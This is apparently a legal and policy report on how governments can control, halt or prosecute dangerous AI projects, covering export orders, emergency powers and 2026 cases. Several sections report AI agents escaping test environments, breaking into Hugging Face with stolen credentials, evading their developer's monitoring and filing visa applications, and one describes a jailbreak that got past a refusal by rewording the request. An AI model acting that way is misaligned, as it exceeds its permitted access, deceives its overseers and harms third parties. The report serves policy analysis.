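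| Tool | What it controlled | What courts allowed | Did the knowledge spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Knowledge, whoever produced it | One judge barred an article; no higher court ruled | Yes, after about six months |
| Patent secrecy orders | Publication of inventions in patent applications | Rarely tested | Mostly unknown, since the orders are secret |
| NSA review of papers | Publication, if the author agreed | No case | Yes |
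| Encryption export rules | Export, including putting code online | Some courts protected source code | Yes, worldwide |
| H5N1 measures | Publication, export of a manuscript, virus samples, funding | A Dutch court required a licence; an appeal undid the ruling | Yes, after a delay of months |

### What these tools could do about AI

American courts would probably give research ideas the most protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment covers the algorithms used in training, which engineers write, read and discuss. A law that classified AI research could therefore lead to prior restraints like the one in the *Progressive* case, and the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm to justify them. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown to cause destruction on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives the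 government a better example, but a judge would be unlikely to consider it comparable to a hydrogen bomb.

Mark and Scher consider a licensing system easier to defend, provided it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government has to justify each refusal. Congress would have to create it.

Weights have a weaker claim to protection. Rozenshtein argues that they are instructions to a machine, since even a skilled engineer cannot read an idea in a list of billions of numbers. On that view, they resemble object code more than Bernstein's program. He allows that a ban on sharing weights might violate people's rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but most people use models on a company's servers. EFF, which represented Bernstein, replies that restricting AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did. The Supreme Court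 has never ruled on whether software is speech, but Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for weights, especially when applied to a secret project, which is not trying to communicate with anyone.

Export law has a gap because it generally doesn't cover published material. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the abandoned January 2025 rule on model weights exempted open-weight models. Under that rule, a developer would have needed a licence to sell dangerous weights to a foreign customer, but could have published the same weights without one.

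Export controls may already apply to a model's outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that export rules cover technical information about weapons and other sensitive goods, whether a person or a machine produced it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no tricks. Every model gave answers that an expert thought the arms export rules would probably cover, in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the answers. The exemption for published information might not apply, because a model can combine public facts into something new and gives its answer to only one user.

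The deemed export rule is the one part of export law that could easily affect a hidden project. If a foreign engineer in California gets export-controlled information from a company's internal model, the company may have made a deemed export and could face a civil fine. Similarly, a new atomic bomb design produced by a model would seem to be Restricted Data, since the definition doesn't depend on who the author is. But someone would have to know about the conversation before either rule could be enforced.

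Lawyers disagree most about whether access to a running model counts as an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access to Anthropic's models as one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this position novel, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts it. Under a 2016 rule, an exporter "releases" technology only by revealing it, and a customer who types a question never sees the weights or the source code. The department could answer that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough.

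Secrecy laws could also make a dangerous project harder to stop. If Congress created a Restricted Data category for AI, an engineer who told a newspaper about a reckless model might be committing a crime, while the company kept training it. A law meant to prevent harm would need to protect people who report to the authorities and restrict dangerous development as well as the disclosure of information about it.

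### Whether the controls bought time

The strongest example in favor of secrecy predates any law on the subject. In 1940 physicists in America withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher cite a history that treats this as a significant setback for the German project, although some historians think the cost of pure graphite mattered more.

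Encryption also spread more slowly than the NSA had feared. Inman told Stanford Magazine that for years there was little demand outside governments, so the agency could still read more foreign messages than it had expected. The export rules probably slowed the spread too, since American companies sold weaker versions of their software abroad in the 1990s, but nobody can say how much of the delay they caused.

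Critics can point to the harm from that delay. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened ciphers of the 1990s, and that attackers could force a connection to use them. Inman himself has changed his mind. After thieves took parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he had the decision again he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. The controls also mainly restrained people who cooperated. Hansen worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design without classified documents, and a foreign cryptographer could ignore American export law.

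Secrecy delays a rediscovery for much less time when many other people are working on the problem. Suppose that one independent team would take six years on average to rediscover an idea, about the gap between GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography and Diffie and Hellman's, and that its chance of success is the same every year. With k such teams, the average wait for the first success is 6/k years. For ten teams, that is about seven months, and far more than ten teams work on AI.

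A delay of a few months can still matter for AI, because the best open-weight models are only about six months behind the best closed ones. The same delay made almost no difference to a country that needed years to build a hydrogen bomb. Withholding weights should also be more effective than withholding ideas. A rival who has learned how a model works still has to get the chips and train one, much as a country with Morland's article still had to get plutonium. That obstacle shrinks every year as training becomes more efficient, whereas making plutonium is still slow and expensive.

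## How a government can order an AI project to stop

No US law gives officials a general power to halt an AI project, so the government has to adapt a law written for something else to stop one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. This is the clearest case so far of a government shutting down a frontier model, although the order restricted only who could use the models and did not stop the company from building more.

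### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its new model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for trusted partners who do defensive security work.

At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An is-informed letter is a notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not say why the restriction was necessary.

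The directive left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that night, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that customers can open an account with little more than an email address and easily disguise their location. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

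Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

In the meantime Anthropic had made concessions that no law required, which it lists in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to catch the technique that had alarmed officials. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for the government's own tests.

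### Two accounts of the flaw

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software.

Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

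CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports Anthropic's claim that it had 90 minutes to respond, received no technical details, and never got a genuine request to cooperate. Anthropic showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert. The researchers had taken open-source code with known flaws, planted more, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. People who defend software make that request every day, and Moussouris concluded that the export controls were harming American cybersecurity.

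Anthropic's later tests support its claim that the jailbreak was minor. In one case Fable 5 had gone further and written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in that result, though outsiders can repeat the test because customers can use those models too. The new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more requests that are harmless.

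Still, officials on 12 June knew of a working bypass for a model that, without its safeguards, could find and exploit flaws better than almost any human expert. They could not tell in a day how much more the bypass would unlock than this one demonstration had shown. That is a reasonable argument for suspending Fable 5 for a few days, but a weaker one for keeping it off the market until July or for sending a letter that gave no reasons.

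### Whether the order was lawful

The US Commerce Department sends is-informed letters fairly often, usually to stop a chip company from supplying a particular Chinese customer that may be involved in weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). None had ever covered every foreign national in the world.

Mayer Brown examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of such a risk, given what the models could do. But the risk that Russian intelligence will use a model doesn't obviously justify banning Canadian lawyers from using it.

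Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it is not tied to particular countries. However, it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and did not need one. A court might well decide that it did need one.

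Either way, the department can control only exports. It relied partly on the deemed-export rule, which covers foreign people inside the United States. The rule fits an Anthropic engineer from France, who works directly with the model weights, much better than it fits a French customer, who never receives the model. The department had taken that view of other cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June.

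The Harvard Law Review essay also compares models with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but exempts machine-readable object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. By the same logic, a conversation with a model should not count as an export merely because rivals can use many such conversations to distil the model. The department could have treated particular answers, such as instructions for attacking a power station, as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter named the models instead.

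So the order was probably lawful for foreign employees with access to the weights and doubtful for everyone else. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under export law and that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency controls. Export law exempts the department from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, so Legion had to show more than that the decision was unreasonable. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left a judge little to decide, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

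### Whether it would work on a secret project

Anthropic obeyed within hours because it had hundreds of millions of users, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and could not risk looking like a lawbreaker. None of that applies to the hypothetical Californian company described earlier, which has no customers and trained a model that can attack power grids.

Lutnick would first have to know which company to send his letter to. The letter would bar that company from giving the model to its foreign employees. This could hurt the company, since many of the best AI researchers come from abroad, although permanent residents do not count as foreign. A company staffed by citizens and permanent residents could comply without changing anything. It could keep training and using the model, and could probably give a copy to another American company, because the letter's restriction on "in-country"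 transfers refers to transfers inside a foreign country.

The letter would be more useful for keeping the model in the United States. Copying the weights to a data centre abroad is an export on almost any reading of the law, and an engineer who did it after receiving the letter could hardly claim ignorance. The letter would help keep the weights within reach of American courts, though the project could continue while officials looked for a better power to stop it.

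### Requests that are hard to refuse

The administration has also influenced AI companies without issuing orders. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. Sources quoted by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without approval. After further government tests, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

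When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is legally correct, since the June executive order rules out a mandatory licence. But the Commerce Department had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor, and a company in OpenAI's position may not feel free to say no to the government.

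The NSA appears to have gone further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, give the reasons, or include a White House response. The official's denial doesn't address his report, since it came five months earlier and concerned GPT-5.6.

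He also describes the closest a government has come to halting AI research, rather than a release. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, which they said posed no immediate threat.

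The request kept a dangerous line of research out of public view for months and gave the NSA time to prepare advice on stronger encryption. The request was possible only because the companies had told the agency what they had found, and a developer that meant to use the results would have had no reason to report them.

This kind of pressure can also weaken the checks that would reveal a hidden capability. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep unreleased models from British government testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In June Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two senior officials about reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers had been told to stop publishing their findings. Such steps may protect sensitive details, but they leave fewer people able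 to contradict a company or the government.

A more open alternative to the requests is also developing. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January. The White House published these dates, so outsiders can at least see whether the companies meet them.

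### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

A government is also a large customer, and it can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline in February, and when it passed he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had ever received. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

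Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). That could have done Anthropic more damage than the export order. Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent chips to it, also sell to the Pentagon. If they had taken Hegseth literally and stopped, Anthropic could have done little training or other work.

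In practice, the label was much less restrictive than that. The department had used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against one designation. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department believed it had paid for, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, Formosa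 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but Anthropic can still sell to everyone else.

In this dispute the government was punishing a company for being too restrictive, which is the opposite of what a power to stop dangerous projects is for. But officials could use such a power to do the same thing. If a law had let them halt any project they considered a risk, they would have been tempted to use it against the company in February.

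### Powers nobody has tried on a dangerous model

If officials knew about the Californian company and wanted to stop it this week, they could use several other laws, but each has a gap.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first and to allocate materials and services accordingly. The government could order the cloud company that rents chips to the project to hand over those chips for defence work. The company would have to comply, and the Act protects it if it breaks other contracts as a result. That might end a training run in days. It would work less well if the project owned its chips, and a court might ask whether the government really needed them. Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it that way against Anthropic in February, to obtain a version of Claude without the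 two restrictions.

Presidents often turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. When a threat comes largely from abroad, the Act lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Californian company has American investors, so the Act would probably not apply to it. If a Gulf investment fund owned a fifth of the project, the president might be able to freeze the fund's stake and much of the company's business. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices will not interpret it broadly. A separate law lets the president block or undo takeovers of American companies, but only when the buyer is foreign.

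Under the Communications Act, the president can close wire communication facilities during a war or a declared threat of war. That might cut a data centre off from the internet, but the chips inside could keep training.

A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and can jail people who disobey it. In an emergency, a federal judge can act the same day without hearing the other side, though such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. But a judge can only act against a legal wrong, and the Californian company has probably committed none. The state could argue that the model is a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers serious threats to public health and safety. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint decades earlier. But lead paint had already poisoned children, and the state would have to convince a judge that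 a model nobody has misused is a comparable danger.

Police could seize the servers, or the government could sue to confiscate them, but neither method is available without an offence. The Fourth Amendment normally requires police to have a warrant, which a judge will grant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Officers can enter without one to prevent imminent serious harm, such as an attack already under way, but a model sitting unused on a disk would be a difficult case. A confiscation suit must concern property connected with a crime. In a complaint about export offences, the Justice Department named the property itself as the defendant and asked the court for a warrant to arrest it. Prosecutors might try the same against a company's servers if the company had sent its model weights abroad without a required licence.

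Emergency powers are broader in Britain. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations to requisition or confiscate property when an emergency is about to happen. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. Like Lutnick's letter, this power does not cover secret projects, because they have put nothing on the market.

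### Taking over a company

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out what has become the standard test, under which a president's authority is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In Truman's case, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes. Congress has not addressed the seizure of AI companies, so a president who took one over would probably start in the uncertain category.

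One statute comes closer to giving the government this power. Since 1948 it has let the president seize a factory that refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. Government lawyers might argue that a data centre is a factory and a model is a supply. But the law is meant to keep the plant running for the armed forces, so the dangerous project would continue as a military one.

The Fifth Amendment would also make the government pay for a company it took over. In June investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, roughly a year's US defence budget. Stopping a project can be much cheaper than owning it, because courts have long allowed governments to ban harmful activities without compensating the people who profit from them. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that put brewers out of business. A company would still sue over an order that destroyed all of its value, and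 the government might lose.

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually means a hearing before the government takes someone's property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials destroy poultry they believed was rotten and leave the owner to sue later. Halting a training run is easier to defend on that basis than destroying a model, because the company can resume if it wins. The company might also claim that an order to stop violated its freedom of speech, but that argument is weaker for a project that isn't trying to publish anything.

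The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected governments to overcome such obstacles. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he predicted that a state would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it thought was close to producing an AI far more capable than people. The events of 2026 fit part of his forecast. An administration that came to office promising to leave AI alone was reviewing unreleased models within 18 months, and the NSA's deputy director now says it wants "access to all the models". But the government has not taken over any company, though several say they are close to automating their own research.

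Nationalisation may have become unnecessary. A government that can use the best models, see them early and delay them by asking has much of what ownership would give it, without having to run the company or pay for it. Bostrom's forecast also depends on officials recognising that a project is close, which is hard when progress comes in many small steps and harder when the project is hidden.

### A legal power to block training

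The R Street Institute regards the June order as the mandatory approval system that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier, with no published criteria. Anthropic also objected to the order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, doubts there is a good answer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls push customers towards foreign rivals, loose ones let adversaries obtain the technology, and no technical fix is permanent.

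Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which capabilities worry them, they could publish a control that applies to every developer, using a temporary category that export law already provides for new technologies. Companies would then know the rule in advance. Because it would still be an export rule, it would not cover a model that stays in the country.

In an essay in early June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the government to be able to block the deployment of a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that it should also be able to block risky training. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes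 a general pause.

Regulating training as well as release would matter a great deal for secret projects. If it were an offence to train a model above some threshold without notifying the government, or to continue after an order to stop, a judge could grant a search warrant or an injunction against a project that breaks no law today. Officials would no longer have to find an unrelated violation. The law would still not help them discover the project, and a threshold based on computing power would cover less every year, as California's does. A workable law would therefore also need a test based on what a model can do, and a power to order cloud companies to cut off a customer as well as to order the customer to stop.

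Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford a compliance department that a new rival may not be able to afford, and it has argued for limits on open-weight models, which compete with its own. A waiting period would hurt the leading companies less if everyone had to observe it.

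On the other hand, Amodei is asking for a power that the government would probably use first against Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable and whose relations with the administration have been poor. A rule that applied only to the most expensive training runs would not affect most start-ups. Whatever Amodei's motive, whether the plan would entrench the leading companies depends on details such as who pays for the tests and whether open-weight developers have to meet conditions that only closed developers can.

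Officials could also abuse the power. Judge Lin's ruling is evidence that they have already used one national security law to punish a critic, and Amodei called for protection against political favouritism in his June essay. It would help to publish the criteria, require written reasons, and have each order expire unless a court renews it. Those safeguards need not slow the government down much, because it can stop the chips first and defend the decision within days. The June letter contained none of them, and Anthropic said the same day that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw.

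## When private projects are investigated and prosecuted

Police and prosecutors have usually acted against dangerous private projects only after the projects had hurt someone, or for an offence such as fraud that had little to do with the danger. AI cases have followed this pattern so far. California's case against OpenAI is a civil suit about an attack that had already happened, and the main criminal cases are about exporting chips.

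### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed research environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

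OpenAI's monitoring did not alert it to the attack. The company says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, demanded documents around the start of October and sued the company on 16 November. Other authorities are still investigating. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala). Fifteen other states have told the company to preserve its records, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, according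 to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

Bonta's suit relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate, and that it let its agents enter other people's computers. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

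He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore any money it gained through unfair competition and give up the profits. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would come to

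80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations very differently. In an earlier case about pelvic implants, California judges counted more than 200,000 misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

OpenAI replies that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It says it has briefed Bonta's office several times, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. It also says it knows of no other incident as severe. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed similar break-ins, which supports OpenAI's point about its competitors. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's claims.

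### Why the case is civil

Bonta criticises how OpenAI develops its models, but California has no rule against developing a dangerous model. His claims depend on what OpenAI told the public and on the danger its agents posed to other people's computers. If the agents had stayed inside the test environment and OpenAI had made no promises about safety, he would have had much less to sue over, even if the models were just as capable of an attack.

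A civil suit is also easier to win than a prosecution. The state generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. The main federal computer crime law requires intent, and Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the AI companies intended their agents' break-ins. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, if it wanted to make an example of one.

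Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He seems willing to investigate a gang that builds a hacking tool, but not a company that carelessly builds a better one. The FBI had not announced any investigation of the attacks by then.

The suit may be most useful for the information it produces. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could give a fuller account of what happened. OpenAI had disclosed 27 of the 80 or more incidents, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted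 copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies obstructing him. A judge can resolve that dispute by ordering the company to produce its internal records, but the public may never see them if the two sides settle the case first.

### Florida's attempt to halt development

Florida has gone further than California by asking a court to restrict development itself. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 28 September he asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. In the motion, he quotes OpenAI's leaders on the need for outside limits and says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

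The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Even if Uthmeier wins, the law he cites allows orders effective throughout Florida, and Tom's Hardware doubts that one would bind OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, outside the state (*Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). Three days before the motion, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had again escaped its test environment. It said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, so the company decides when the pause ends.

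### No fines yet under the new AI laws

No frontier developer appears to have been fined yet under California's AI transparency law, SB 53, or the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to fine frontier developers under the AI Act only since August. Only California's attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

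SB 53 would be harder to use against OpenAI than the older laws Bonta is relying on, although its maximum fine is 400 times the penalty he is seeking for each violation. The attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so it would not normally count as a reportable incident under SB 53. The state could argue that the agents' deception of OpenAI made the attack reportable, or that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework. Both arguments would require detailed evidence from inside the company, whereas under the older laws Bonta can start from OpenAI's public statements and an attack that nobody disputes.

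### What the Super Intelligence Force wants to know

On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In mid-October its leaders warned AI companies not to delay reporting incidents or avoid responsibility for them, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing a system for companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

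The task force calls incident reporting a national security duty that companies cannot treat as voluntary. But it has not said how it would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. No statute appears to create such a duty. Clayton is considering mandatory reporting, and the task force's recommendations are due around mid-February 2027.

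Its first case was minor. Between May and August, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Anthropic reported this, and the department processed none of the applications. Clayton said officials told the company to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent it from happening again. His idea of responsibility is much broader than Patel's. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

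Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, expects to enforce existing law through the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. He has also suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, with the government still able to verify their findings.

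Like most of SB 53's incident reporting, these demands concern things that have already gone wrong. A reporting system aimed at secret projects would also have to cover alarming test results.

### Prosecutions for smuggling chips

Federal prosecutors have been much more active where Congress and the Commerce Department have given them a clear rule. On 1 October authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). They charged him with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. They say he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to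 China.

The evidence is ordinary paperwork, including bank records, a purchase order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, a packing list for a shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China. At about $35,000 a chip, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s, less than a tenth of the number in the earlier worked example.

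Prosecutors say the shipments began in 2023, about three years before the arrest. That is long enough to buy the chips, train a model and replace it with a better one. Lui faces more than 20 years in prison if convicted on every count, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In March prosecutors also charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a large server manufacturer, with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty.

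Sentences can be far shorter than the maximum. In June, a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

None of these charges requires prosecutors to show what the buyers did with the chips. That makes the cases simpler, but it also means prosecutors can't use these charges against a project that buys its chips legally.

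### Four projects outside AI

Private groups have pursued dangerous or alarming work in other fields too.

| Project | Who raised the alarm | Time to official action | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons, Japan | Neighbours, then police chemists | Eight months from the neighbours' complaints to the main raid | Murder and preparation for murder |
| He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, China | A journalist | Four days to an order to stop; 13 months to a sentence | Illegal medical practice |
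| Unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California | A city inspector | Ten months to an arrest | Misbranded medical tests and false statements, later fraud |
| OTRAG's rockets, West Germany | The Soviet Union, among other governments | About two years to expulsion from Zaire | None |

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with thousands of followers and enough money to build its own chemical plant. It tried to make botulinum toxin in 1990, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, and neighbours noticed only a bad smell. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

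The following month, villagers near the group's compound by Mount Fuji complained of fumes. By November, police chemists had found sarin residue in the soil there. A newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995, and the group hurried to disguise the plant. Police planned a large raid for 22 March. Two days earlier, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

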